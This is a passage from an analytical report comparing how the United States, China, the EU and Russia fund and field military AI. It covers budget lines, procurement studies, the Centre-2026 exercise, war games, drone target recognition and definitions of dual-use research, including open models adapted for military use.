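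DAWG's $1 billion in the regular budget has had more support. Congress usually funds defence in two steps. An authorization act permits programmes and sets policy, and an appropriations act supplies the money. The House passed an authorization bill with the full $1 billion, and the Senate Armed Services Committee backed the same amount. The House Appropriations Committee also included it in its spending bill, alongside money for older channels into the technology industry. The committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) lists $1.1 billion for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and $600 million for a programme that speeds new products into service. None of these bills had become law by early December.

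Senate Republican appropriators offered DAWG more in the draft they released on 16 November. The draft moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the regular budget. It includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the armed services, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If this is in addition to the original $1 billion, DAWG's programmes would receive $4 billion, about 7 percent of the request.

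A stopgap law that President Trump signed on 2 September funds the Pentagon at 2026 levels until 11 December and bars most new programmes and faster production. At its 2026 rate, DAWG would receive roughly $45 million for the ten weeks the law covers.

Another stopgap looks likely, as the White House has asked for one until 31 March, with exceptions for urgent programmes. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes exceptions for programmes including missile defence, submarines, munitions and a new battleship, but none for drones or AI computing. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command also faces doubts in Congress, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The $102.5 billion is therefore good evidence of what the administration wants, but not of what the United States spends.

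### China: military-civil fusion

For decades, Chinese leaders have wanted civilian industry to serve the armed forces, and Xi Jinping made this aim, known as military-civil fusion, a national strategy in the mid-2010s. In 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission to direct it, with Xi as chairman. The government's AI plan that year called for AI research institutes, companies and military units to share results and resources.

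China's military-civil fusion policy consists of many ordinary arrangements. Local governments set up investment funds for companies with both civilian and military customers. Universities run defence laboratories alongside civilian ones. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises some of its needs on public procurement websites, where private companies can look for work. A company that wants sensitive contracts must first obtain security credentials, which takes time and money. The policy also allows defence institutes to turn their research into civilian products.

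The speech recognition company iFlytek sells translation devices and classroom software, and in 2017 China's science ministry chose it to lead a national platform for speech technology. An affiliated company, iFlytek Digital, has sold AI products to the military. Public support for speech recognition can therefore help the PLA without passing through the defence budget. How much it helps is harder to establish, because classroom speech software needs extra work before it can handle military radio traffic.

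Procurement records give the best public view of these sales. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers sorted the winners by type. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two.

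State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long military ties were still the leading suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were companies that report no state ownership, which the researchers call nontraditional vendors. Most of these companies were founded after 2010.

*Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), found a similar pattern. It identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020. Most of the suppliers were young private technology companies. The study estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as it estimated the American military was spending at the time.

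Both studies rely on what the PLA chose to publish, so they omit secret contracts, which probably include those for the most advanced weapons. Counting contracts also gives a translation licence the same weight as a drone control system, so the large share of private companies among repeat winners doesn't mean they received most of the money.

American officials often treat China's military-civil fusion policy as a system that gives the PLA whatever Chinese companies invent. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai, 2021) argues that fusion was closer to an ambition, held back by bureaucracy and the dominance of state-owned arms makers. The procurement records fit either view. They show that private companies sell AI to the PLA, but American companies also sell AI to the Pentagon, and the United States has no such policy. To show that the policy caused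 the sales, researchers would need evidence that officials directed a company's research or that a military purpose shaped a civilian subsidy, which award notices don't contain.

China's official defence budget leaves out some military spending. The 2024 budget was 1.67 trillion yuan, or about $232 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated military spending that year at $314 billion, about 35 percent more. SIPRI includes items that the government pays for elsewhere, such as the paramilitary police, some military research and payments to former soldiers. The Pentagon estimated that spending was 40 to 90 percent above the official budget.

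These corrections still miss most of what makes fusion distinctive. If a city subsidises a computing centre and a drone company later trains a military model there, the subsidy remains civilian in the official budget and probably in outside estimates too. But counting the whole centre as military spending would be just as misleading if its other customers were banks and hospitals.

### Europe: two funds and a legal border

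The European Union separates civilian and military funding because of how its powers developed. Its treaties bar the common budget from paying for military operations, and for most of its history the EU funded only civilian research. It worked around the treaty restriction with the European Defence Fund, which began in 2021 and treats defence research as support for industry and technology.

The fund started with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, roughly a third for research and two-thirds for developing equipment. It can pay the full cost of research but usually a smaller share of later work such as prototypes. A project normally needs at least three organisations from three different countries. National governments, rather than the fund, buy finished weapons, sometimes with help from other EU schemes. One of these is a €150 billion defence loan programme, adopted in 2025, which can cover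 military AI.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, started with €95.5 billion for the same seven years, about twelve times as much. Its founding regulation requires the research it funds to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". This rule applies to a project's purpose, so a civilian project can qualify even if its technology also has military uses.

Suppose a university and a drone company want to build software that finds people in smoke. If they design it for firefighters, Horizon Europe can fund them. If they add the goal of finding enemy soldiers, they have to apply to the defence fund, find partners in enough countries and follow stricter security rules. If an army later asks to buy the finished firefighting version, the civilian rule does not forbid the sale, though export controls and the terms of the grant may still apply. The division between civilian and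 military funding therefore controls the aims of publicly funded research much better than the later use of its results.

In January 2024, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs the research programmes, published a white paper to start a debate about loosening the civilian-only rule. The Commission offered three options: improve cooperation between the existing programmes, drop the rule in parts of the next research programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use research.

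The EU has since moved towards opening its civilian funding to dual-use and defence technology. In April 2025 the Commission proposed letting the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that invests in start-ups, support companies working on such technology. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the wider package that November. In July 2025 the Commission also proposed a €175 billion research programme for 2028 to 2034 that would be open to dual-use projects. Parliament and the national governments must approve that plan.

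Supporters of relaxing the EU's separation of civilian and military research funding say the current approach wastes money. AI that recognises objects or steers a drone works in much the same way for civilian and military users, so strict separation may lead the EU to pay twice for similar research. It may also deter start-ups from taking civilian grants if they hope to sell to defence ministries later. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made this argument more urgent, because small companies there adapted commercial drones for combat far faster than traditional arms programmes could have.

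Horizon Europe, a civilian programme, depends on open publication and foreign partners, and opponents worry that military partners may want to keep results secret or exclude researchers from some countries. Some scientists object to weapons work on principle. Others fear that defence projects would take money from health or climate research unless the total budget grew to match.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different projects. A shared programme for basic computer vision would avoid some duplication and require little secrecy. A project to recognise a particular army's vehicles would need secrecy from the start, and combining it with open research would save little. Because projects differ in this way, labelling each call for proposals as civilian or dual-use would work better than one rule for the entire programme, and researchers would know what they were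 joining before they applied.

National ministries pay for most European military AI, and Horizon Europe's civilian-only rule does not bind them. EU member states together spent €343 billion on defence in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency, while the European Defence Fund awards a little over €1 billion a year.

### What legislators can see

American legislators get far more detail about defence spending than Chinese ones. The Pentagon publishes thousands of budget lines, and committees can change them individually. China's National People's Congress approves a defence total, but the public version has no breakdown by project. The European Parliament helps set the budget and rules for the EU's funds, and the Commission publishes the topics, partners and grants for defence fund projects. How much is visible in the much larger national budgets depends on each country's parliament.

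Funding defence through reconciliation weakens the American advantage in budget transparency. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon roughly $150 billion, often for broad purposes and without the usual explanatory report that ties each provision to a budget line. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House defence spending panel, complained that the department took ten months to explain how it would spend the money. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending—and the Future of Trump’s Battleship* reports that Republicans on the committee shared many of her concerns.

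The Pentagon said its regular 2027 budget would buy 32 F-35s and the mandatory request another 53. But it had credited all the expected savings from a long-term contract to the regular budget and split some components unevenly between the two. The committee calculated that the regular budget would buy only six aircraft. A budget could overstate the number of drones it buys in the same way if one bill paid for the vehicles and another for the software that controls them.

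Legislators can also demand information before they release money. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would restrict DAWG's funds, and the defence secretary's travel budget, until the department delivers reports that earlier laws required. But a single budget line of $53.6 billion gives Congress little detail to examine. The department published a five-part breakdown but said further details of the drone plan were classified.

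### How fast the money moves

Hurst argued that reconciliation suits fast-changing technology because the Pentagon can choose when to commit the money. The 2025 law gives the department until September 2029, but it had committed 97.5 percent of its share by the end of September 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. That figure does not measure whether the purchases were good ones.

The regular American budget process is much slower. The Pentagon still had no full-year budget more than seven months after it published its detailed 2027 request. A stopgap law can prevent the military from starting a new programme to buy a drone, even though private companies can update the drone's software in a week.

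The European Defence Fund invites applications once a year, and a successful team typically waits about a year between applying and signing its grant. That wait is reasonable for a new radar but very long for drone software. Projects must also involve several countries, which adds negotiations but gives more than one army a reason to buy the result.

China may field military AI faster, since its leaders don't have to bargain with an opposition over each budget. Private suppliers still have to get security credentials before they can supply the PLA. The procurement studies can't confirm that China is faster, because an award notice gives only the date of a contract. Researchers would also need to know when the PLA first asked for the equipment and when soldiers could use it.

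### Moving technology across the border

In the United States, AI technology moves most easily between civilian and military uses when a company can sell nearly the same product to both kinds of customer. The Pentagon then benefits from investment that commercial customers have already paid for. But the company can refuse or set conditions, as the dispute with Anthropic showed. With more computers of its own, the Pentagon would depend less on commercial data centres, though it would still need someone else's models to run on those computers.

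Licences, subsidies and party influence give Chinese officials more ways to push a reluctant company. This makes it harder for the company to refuse, but its civilian products may still be unfit for combat. Because of military-civil fusion, a Chinese company with purely civilian business may also lose foreign customers and suppliers who assume that it works for the PLA.

In the EU, research results can move from civilian to military use more easily than funding can. A team that develops a firefighting drone with a Horizon Europe grant may sell the finished software to an army, but it can't use the rest of the grant to prepare a military version. It has to find a defence ministry or private investor to pay for that work, or wait for the European Defence Fund's next annual call and apply.

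## What Russia's war games and exercises show about its military AI

Russia reveals far less about its defence spending than the United States or South Korea. Its 2026 federal budget set aside about 12.9 trillion roubles for "national defence", but the government keeps the details of most of that spending secret and publishes no total for military AI. Outsiders have to judge the programme from war games, exercises, official announcements and combat.

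A war game is a simulated conflict in which players or models make decisions but no forces move. A military exercise is a rehearsal with real troops and equipment, and is usually scripted.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| War game | Which wars planners think about and what they assume | Whether a weapon works or a plan would succeed |
| Exercise | That equipment exists, runs and has trained operators | How it performs against an enemy who fights back |
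| Announcement | What officials want to build, or want others to believe | That a system works at the claimed scale |
| Combat use | What has reached the front and, from wreckage, what is inside it | How often it works, unless someone also counts the failures |

The categories can overlap. A video of a drone hitting a tank comes from combat, but if a ministry chose it from a thousand recordings, it is only slightly better evidence than an announcement.

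### The Centre-2026 exercise

The Centre-2026 exercise ran from 28 September to 3 October 2026 and involved about 47,000 troops at 11 training ranges and on the Caspian Sea. President Putin watched the main stage on 2 October at the Chebarkul range in the Urals. The business daily Kommersant's *В Минобороны России назвали цели учений «Центр-2026»* (2026) reports that over 2,000 of the troops had fought in Ukraine.

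Reports differ on how many machines were used. According to the Indian newspaper Jagran, the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said the exercise at the Chebarkul range involved over 600 drones and over 60 robotic systems, along with about 6,000 troops and 700 vehicles and weapons. Elbalad (2026), an Egyptian news site, gives lower figures from the Russian defence ministry for the same range, with over 500 drones and over 50 robotic systems. Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian site, reports more than 600 pieces of equipment in total, including aircraft, drones and robots. That number may cover only the part of the exercise in which allied troops practised sealing off a settlement.

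The first two counts could both be true, since 600 is "more than 500". But neither shows how many drones flew, how many were of the same type or how many used AI.

Belarus, China, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan and Tajikistan sent contingents. iDNES.cz (2026), citing the Russian state news agency TASS, reports that 41 countries were represented, whereas the state broadcaster Vesti put the number at almost 60. The difference seems to come from the number of observer countries, which is 33 according to TASS and 51 in 7info's *Коц назвал главные особенности учений «Центр-2026» в России* (2026). Adding the six countries that sent contingents and the two that sent only staff groups gives totals of 41 and 59.

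The exercise was much smaller than Centre-2019, which involved 128,000 people according to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info. The site describes this as a shift to compact, high-tech forces, but it compares the 2019 total with only the 6,000 troops at Chebarkul, when the comparable figure is 47,000. Much of the Russian army was also fighting in Ukraine, so the exercise was not necessarily smaller because machines had replaced soldiers. According to iDNES.cz, 800 of the soldiers and about 300 vehicles were due to return to the war afterwards.

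### Remote control is not AI

The crewless tanks attracted the most attention. *В учениях "Центр-2026" прорыв обеспечила безэкипажная бронегруппа* (2026), in the state newspaper Российская газета, describes the T-90M tanks and a heavy assault vehicle called Shturm as remotely controlled. A person elsewhere steers and fires such a vehicle using a video feed, which protects the crew but doesn't require the machine to recognise or decide anything.

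The Ukrainian outlet OBOZ.UA claims that Shturm's operators had to sit in a second tank within a few kilometres to stay connected, and that Shturm got stuck on rough ground with no crew aboard to free it. OBOZ.UA is openly hostile to the Russian army and names no source for the claim that Shturm got stuck, so that claim is weak evidence. The limited control range is more plausible, because a radio-controlled vehicle needs a reliable signal.

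Smaller Bogomol, Impuls and Depesha ground robots carried ammunition and supplies, while Kurier robots attacked mock bunkers with flamethrowers. Other robots laid light bridges across trenches. Airborne troops dropped ground robots by parachute for the first time. Ведомости's *Минобороны рассказало, какое вооружение применили на учениях «Центр-2026»* (2026) summarises the ministry's list of weapons, which includes a laser, crewless tanks and robots but doesn't mention AI.

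Two systems are harder to classify. A new ground-launched missile can hit targets up to 20 kilometres away. An operator can take over during the last part of its flight, so it evidently flies some of the way by itself, but guided missiles have done that for decades. The T-90M tanks also carried Arena, which detects incoming threats by radar and shoots them down. Arena reportedly destroyed several kinds of drones. It reacts too fast for a person to approve each shot, so it arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. But its basic design predates modern machine learning, and a weapon can act on its own by following fixed rules.

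In these descriptions, Centre-2026 demonstrated remote control and older forms of automation but no AI, though some of the drones may have carried recognition software. Russian accounts suggest that the drones worked within a single automated command system, but Pogled.info notes that nobody has independently confirmed this.

Jamming the radio signals would have been a better test, because a remotely controlled drone loses its pilot when the signal fails, while a drone with working target recognition may be able to continue. Alexander Kots, a pro-war Russian correspondent, concedes in 7info that the exercise had no enemy jamming, no hostile drones hunting the vehicles and no difficult weather. His admission is more credible because he otherwise praises the exercise.

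### The General Staff's computer war games

On 8 September 2026 the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative outlet, published an investigation into war games that the General Staff runs at its academy in Moscow. The Ukrainian outlets Babel and UNITED24 Media both retell it at length, the latter in *Inside Russia’s Secret War Games Where Generals Seized Gotland and Defeated NATO*. UNITED24 Media has links to the Ukrainian government.

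The officers sit in an underground hall in front of a large digital map. More than a thousand can take part, some by secure link from other cities. One team plays Russia against an enemy team usually made up of academy instructors who know how NATO armies fight. Umpires add problems, such as a loss of communications or a nuclear strike, and a computer calculates the losses and updates the map. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, leads the review afterwards.

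The Russian contractor RusBITech built the first version of the main program, Spektr-7E, in 2009. By 2021 the program contained about 5,000 digital models of weapons, units and other objects. Commanders prepare several versions of a plan, and other officers, some in tank or helicopter simulators, try to carry them out. The program records what everyone does, so the staff can replay the same battle with different decisions.

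Officers can play against another team or against "artificial intelligence", according to the Ukrainian site Censor.net. That phrase may mean little more than a computer opponent like those in strategy games, which follows rules written by programmers. The system was first built in 2009, so it is poor evidence that Russian generals use modern AI to plan wars, and it is very different from war games in which language models play the commanders. Life.ru, a pro-government outlet, mentions an argument in the defence ministry's journal that AI would allow large battle calculations in real time. This is a hoped-for benefit, and it doesn't show that the academy can already make such calculations.

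The scenarios included a 2017 campaign involving the Swedish island of Gotland and a 2018 war against the United States and Japan with over 320,000 virtual troops. In 2021 the military ran war games related to an operation against Ukraine almost every month, UNITED24 Media reports. The February 2022 invasion still failed to bring the quick victory Moscow wanted.

Repeating a war game can increase confidence without adding information. For example, a program might assume that an attack succeeds if the attackers outnumber the defenders by at least three to one. If there are 90,000 attackers and 40,000 defenders, but intelligence officers predict that half of the defenders will give up, the program calculates a ratio of 4.5 to 1 and predicts success. If all the defenders fight, the ratio is 2.25 to 1 and the attack fails. Running the game a hundred times would still produce a hundred victories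 because each run uses the same wrong estimate.

The military analyst David Sharp argues in Babel that if commanders mistake their wishes for reality, their war games will never include the scenarios in which they lose. Babel adds that officers in an authoritarian system may be afraid to report that the enemy is stronger than their superiors would like, and that intelligence agencies may supply distorted data. Better software would not remove either problem, and more realistic graphics could make a bad assumption more convincing.

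This is a plausible explanation for Russia's failure in 2022, but showing that the games caused it would require the results from 2021. Political leaders might have ignored games that predicted a hard war, or the invasion's planners might have worked separately from the academy.

The General Staff did change the assumptions in its games after the invasion, based on what Russian forces had learned through heavy losses. It held two large games in April 2022, the first with nearly 1,300 students and teachers from 15 military colleges. According to Babel, the scenario no longer had a continuous front line, and it included foreign fighters and cities that Russian troops had bypassed after failing to capture them.

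Western armies face the same difficulty. Halstead recounts in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* that American officers ran eight tabletop games before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, and that Ukrainian officials later judged them unsuccessful because the methods no longer suited the war. Some war-gaming specialists disagree, saying this verdict ignores the games' context. In a German game, Russia captured an important Lithuanian city with only 12,000 troops. Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT (2026), reported critics' objection that the players had allowed this even though Lithuania's own forces are several times larger. A game that one's own side loses can still be useful, as long as the loss doesn't result from leaving out much of the defending force.

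### What officials announced in autumn 2026

Russian officials made more specific claims about AI in the two months after Centre-2026. On 12 October the defence ministry announced a service that gives drone developers access to video from combat flights for training neural networks. Sputnik, a state news agency, reported in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that over 40 organisations had joined. The footage comes from fixed-wing drones and multirotors, including FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

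Such footage is valuable because vehicles at the front are often camouflaged, damaged or half hidden by smoke, and a model trained on clean pictures may miss them. Providing it is also state support that would probably not appear in an AI budget. The number of organisations that have joined is a weak measure of success, since joining may only mean opening an account. A better measure would be how many have trained a model that finds targets in footage it wasn't trained on.

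Deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin gave the fullest official account in a November interview with Коммерсантъ, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*. He described Svod, a set of linked digital services that collects information from radars and other sensors and displays it on a map. Belousov had ordered the army to introduce it in all six troop groupings by September 2026. Shcherbinin said all six were using it "to one extent or another" by then, which could mean anything from a few offices to most units.

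Shcherbinin said that Svod doesn't command troops and that the commander chooses which weapon to use. Life.ru's earlier report on the Centre grouping describes a more automated system. After ten months of combat trials, the command there said it had built a "unified automated" strike system that quickly passes target coordinates to artillery and drone crews. The two accounts are compatible if the software only passes on the coordinates and a person still approves the strike, in which case the word "automated" could suggest more than the system does.

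Svod may contain little AI, because putting radar data on a map doesn't require any. But the ministry stores everything that passes through Svod, and Shcherbinin said this data can be used to train military neural networks and AI decision aids.

The ministry is also introducing separate AI decision-support systems, some of which are already undergoing combat trials, according to Коммерсантъ. They combine intelligence from several sources, including satellites, to identify objects and the connections between them. They can then recommend targets, and weapons to use against them, based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. In *Russian Defense Ministry testing out AI on battlefield*, the state agency TASS repeated the claim about trials. Neither account names a product or gives an error rate, and a system in combat trials may not be widely used or work well.

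The ministry's language model is easier to assess because Shcherbinin described its users and tasks. More than 2,000 people in over 35 central command bodies have access. They use it to search and summarise laws and draft short notes, according to Коммерсантъ's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек*. The ministry still has to add its own orders and manuals. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil had roughly 850 times as many users by September.

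Accounts of a ministry meeting in July made the model sound more important. L'Antidiplomatico's *Russia, IA e droni al centro della trasformazione militare* (2026), an Italian article that relays official claims, reported that command bodies already used it in the daily management of military activities. A reader could easily have imagined a model that helps to direct battles, rather than one that does the useful office work of searching laws.

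The ministry can also test AI tools that its normal rules don't yet allow. Коммерсантъ reports that in these tests, which the ministry calls military-technical experiments, it limits the number of users and may put the tool on a separate part of its network. It then assesses the risks and sets requirements for wider use. This is a sensible way to test office software, but the officials who judge a tool may be the same ones who want to introduce it quickly.

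Putin told an AI conference in Moscow on 26 November that the Russian army actively uses AI, a claim the Chinese portal China.com put in its headline. He also said that Russia was developing its own foundation models, the large general models on which more specialised software is built, and called for a revision of the national AI strategy that runs to 2036. His remarks indicate the government's goals but don't help to measure the army's AI capabilities.

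### Onboard AI in Russian drones

Combat provides better evidence than exercises do of what Russia actually uses. The Russian business magazine Expert distinguishes several tasks that AI can do on a drone. Detection finds an object in the image, recognition estimates what it is, and tracking follows its movement. A drone may do all three while a person still chooses the target, so these tasks alone do not make it an autonomous weapon.

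Expert reports that in November 2025 the state-owned arms group Rostec announced mass production of the GOEN-60, a drone sight that uses a neural network to detect targets. The announcement doesn't show how many sights reached the front or how often they misidentified targets. Ukraine uses drones that keep following a chosen target after losing contact with the operator, so the general technique is practical.

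Investigators can test such claims by examining wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and similar machines, on a Chinese-made board. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to foreign parts in Russian weapons, but other specialists can check a physical component more easily than a minister's claim.

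The chip shows that the drone could run a neural network. To learn what the network did, investigators also need the software. They need the settings for that flight to learn whether an operator could overrule the network. A hit doesn't show that the network worked, because a pilot may have steered the drone all the way. To estimate reliability, investigators would need to know how many drones flew with the network in use and how many of those missed.

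The share of Russian drones that carry such software is also uncertain. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, ran a war game in which Russia flew about 5,000 drone sorties a day. Ruben Stewart, who directed the game, said this was half of what Russia flies in Ukraine, according to UNIAN's *Russia Could Seize Part of NATO Territory During an Attack*, which implies about 10,000 sorties a day there. If one percent of those used AI to choose targets, that would be 100 flights a day. Investigators couldn't tell one percent from ten by examining wrecks unless the wrecks were a fair sample, and they tend to examine unusual drones first.

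Stewart's estimate is evidence of large numbers of drones, not of AI. Thousands of drones with human pilots can overwhelm a defence without any AI. Groups of drones that coordinate their own movements are harder to build. Experts cite overloaded communications, limited computing power on each drone and limited human attention as obstacles. A person who supervises more drones has to leave more decisions to the software.

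### Money, chips and foreign models

Russia's budget secrecy makes it impossible to calculate a figure comparable to South Korea's total for AI and uncrewed systems. L'Antidiplomatico reports an official claim that drone deliveries more than doubled in a year, but drone purchases are a poor guide to AI spending in Russia, just as they are in the United States.

CNews' *Экс-главу военного НИИ, занимающегося разработкой и аттестацией ПО, посадили на 13 лет* (July 2026) reported a 13-year prison sentence for the former head of the 27th Central Research Institute, a defence ministry institute that develops and certifies software. The case involved ten bribes from his own staff, worth 7 million roubles in total. One conviction can't show how much money the ministry wastes, but it is a reason to doubt that the amount spent on software, if it were known, would be a good measure of the results.

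Arms companies used to develop almost all new systems, but Shcherbinin now wants the armed forces to build the most important technology themselves, especially tools that the front needs urgently, according to Novosti's *RUSKI ZVANIČKIK IZ MINISTARSTVA ODBRANE OTKRIO KAKO ĆE IZGLEDATI NOVI RATOVI*. Soldiers and volunteers already write some of the programs, and the ministry hopes to add the most popular ones to Svod in 2027. Unpaid work like this would not appear even in a public budget.

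Chips remain a weakness for Russia. The United States restricts exports of advanced processors to Russia, but small modules such as the one in the V2U drone have many civilian uses and can reach Russia through traders in other countries. A drone needs only one of these modules, while training a leading language model takes thousands of much larger processors, which are harder to buy and hide. Sanctions may therefore slow Russia's work on large models more than its work on target recognition.

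Russian developers have also used foreign models. The technology company Yandex said in 2025 that it had begun training one of its main language models from the published weights of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. This saves computing power, and a model with downloaded weights can run on a closed network without its original maker's help. A "Russian" model may therefore rest partly on Chinese work. Коммерсантъ names the Russian legal databases that the ministry's assistant connects to, but not the model it runs on.

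### How far the official picture holds

According to L'Antidiplomatico, Moscow aims to integrate AI, drones and robots at every level of the armed forces. The evidence for drones is strong, since Russia uses them in huge numbers every day. There is reasonable evidence that the army collects combat data and shares information digitally, and that some of its drones can recognise targets. The claim that AI helps commanders choose targets well is based almost entirely on officials' statements.

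In KP.RU's *В Минобороны РФ оценили заявления Palantir и Anduril о применении ИИ*, Shcherbinin says that the American companies' accounts of AI in combat contain a good deal of marketing and that some of their products are only prospects. Claims about his own ministry's unnamed decision aids deserve the same caution.

Russia may also have better systems than it shows. The army had good reason to keep its most sensitive software out of an exercise attended by dozens of foreign delegations, and a secret budget can hide successful projects as well as waste. But if foreign governments assumed that Russian AI was highly capable and set their own spending to match, they would be relying on the same kind of untested assumption that can make a war game's results misleading.

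## Dual-use research and the path from civilian to military AI

Research is "dual-use" if its results can serve both civilian and military ends, as most AI research can. For example, Yandex could build a Russian language model on Alibaba's Qwen because Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and an army can download the same weights. The term also has narrower meanings, and arguments about state funding often switch from one meaning to another.

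### What counts as dual use

US export rules define a dual-use item as one with civil uses as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, according to *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2025), from the US export-control agency BIS. The EU definition, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, explicitly includes software and technology. Read literally, both definitions cover lorries, batteries and boots, so the label "dual-use" alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an item is. Governments therefore publish lists of items that need a licence, usually with technical thresholds.

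Biologists often use "dual use" in a much narrower sense. Their usual definition comes from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. It covers research that "could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly diverted" or that could threaten health, the environment or national security. The classic case is an experiment that makes a virus more contagious. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that nothing in this definition limits it to the life sciences. Research is dual-use in this sense if someone could foreseeably misuse the result with grave consequences. That includes misuse by a criminal with no link to any army, but not an army's lawful purchase of delivery software.

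A third meaning of "dual-use" applies to a whole field. AI is a general-purpose technology, and almost every advance in it has some military use, though not every AI paper gives an army a significant advantage. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) contrasts AI with lasers and combustion engines, which militaries used in specific devices such as tanks. A better language model can improve intelligence analysis, maintenance and recruitment at once.

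American policy has mixed these meanings. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used the term "dual-use foundation model" but defined such models by serious risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or enabling powerful cyberattacks. A model that only helped an army write better supply orders would not have met this definition. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adopts the order's description and notes that AI has no standard definition of a dual-use capability.

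Three cases show how the meanings come apart.

| Case | Has civilian and military uses | Foreseeable, grave misuse | Almost every advance has military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method for recognising half-hidden objects | Yes | Not by itself | Largely |
| Warehouse robot controller | Yes | No | No |
| General language model | Yes | Depends on what it can do | Yes |

The same image-recognition method can find a hiker under trees or a tank under a net. A published description of the method is still several steps away from a weapon, and the worst uses depend on which images someone trains it on. A paper on training it to pick out members of an ethnic minority would be research of concern, because the misuse is easy to foresee.

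How easily an army can adopt a technology does not determine how much harm the technology can do. The robot controller, which steers machines between shelves on a flat floor, is the easiest of the three to transfer because an army could install it in a supply depot without changing the code. It is probably also the least dangerous, because it relies on smooth floors and an accurate map and would be nearly useless on a battlefield.

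The language model is the hardest to classify because its maker may not know everything it can do. If tests show that it can find serious flaws in a power station's software, it is a concern whether or not an army ever buys it. Even if tests don't reveal this ability, the model still has thousands of routine military uses.

### From a published model to a military tool

Spin-off is the transfer of military technology to civilian use. DARPA's computer network, an ancestor of the internet, is the standard example. Spin-on is the reverse, and it now matters more in AI because private companies lead the field. The Chinese army has asked suppliers for DJI camera drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek's algorithms, according to CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

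The best-documented early case of spin-on with an open language model is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers described in a paper in June 2024. Some of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They adapted Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published, to gather intelligence and answer military questions. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) identifies the base model as Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama. Either way, the model had 13 billion parameters (individual weights).

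Obtaining such a model costs almost nothing. At two bytes per parameter, 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An army also has many models to choose from. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. By downloading a model, an army avoids the most expensive part of the work, which is training a capable one from scratch.

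The next step is to collect military data. ChatBIT's developers used 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a research executive at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train other models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT was built on Llama, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text. A hundred thousand examples can teach a model military vocabulary and the expected form of an answer, but they are much less likely to teach it which of two contradictory intelligence reports to believe.

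Good military data is hard to get. Much of it is secret, and different units store it in different formats. An army that hasn't fought recently has little data from real combat, which is one reason Russia's collection of drone footage is valuable. A civilian laboratory can publish the best vision model in the world without providing any labelled images of military targets, such as camouflaged missile launchers.

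Engineers can adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small, specialised collection of examples. A university laboratory has enough computing power to do this with a model of ChatBIT's size. It is harder to find out whether the fine-tuning worked. The ChatBIT paper reported that the tool beat some models that were about 90 percent as capable as ChatGPT-4. But according to Pomfret and Pang, the paper didn't explain how it defined performance or mention whether anyone had put the tool into service.

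The hardware needed to run a large AI model is manageable in an office but difficult to fit on a small drone. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes Chinese military papers that praise the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek because they run on Huawei's less advanced processors. One paper claims that DeepSeek's smaller size lets it run on drones, but this can't be true of the full models. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and experts at a Chinese artillery academy agree that it is too big for small autonomous machines. They prefer V3, which they describe as more compact, but the published V3 is the same size as R1, so they may have meant a reduced version. Small models do fit on a drone, but they are less capable.

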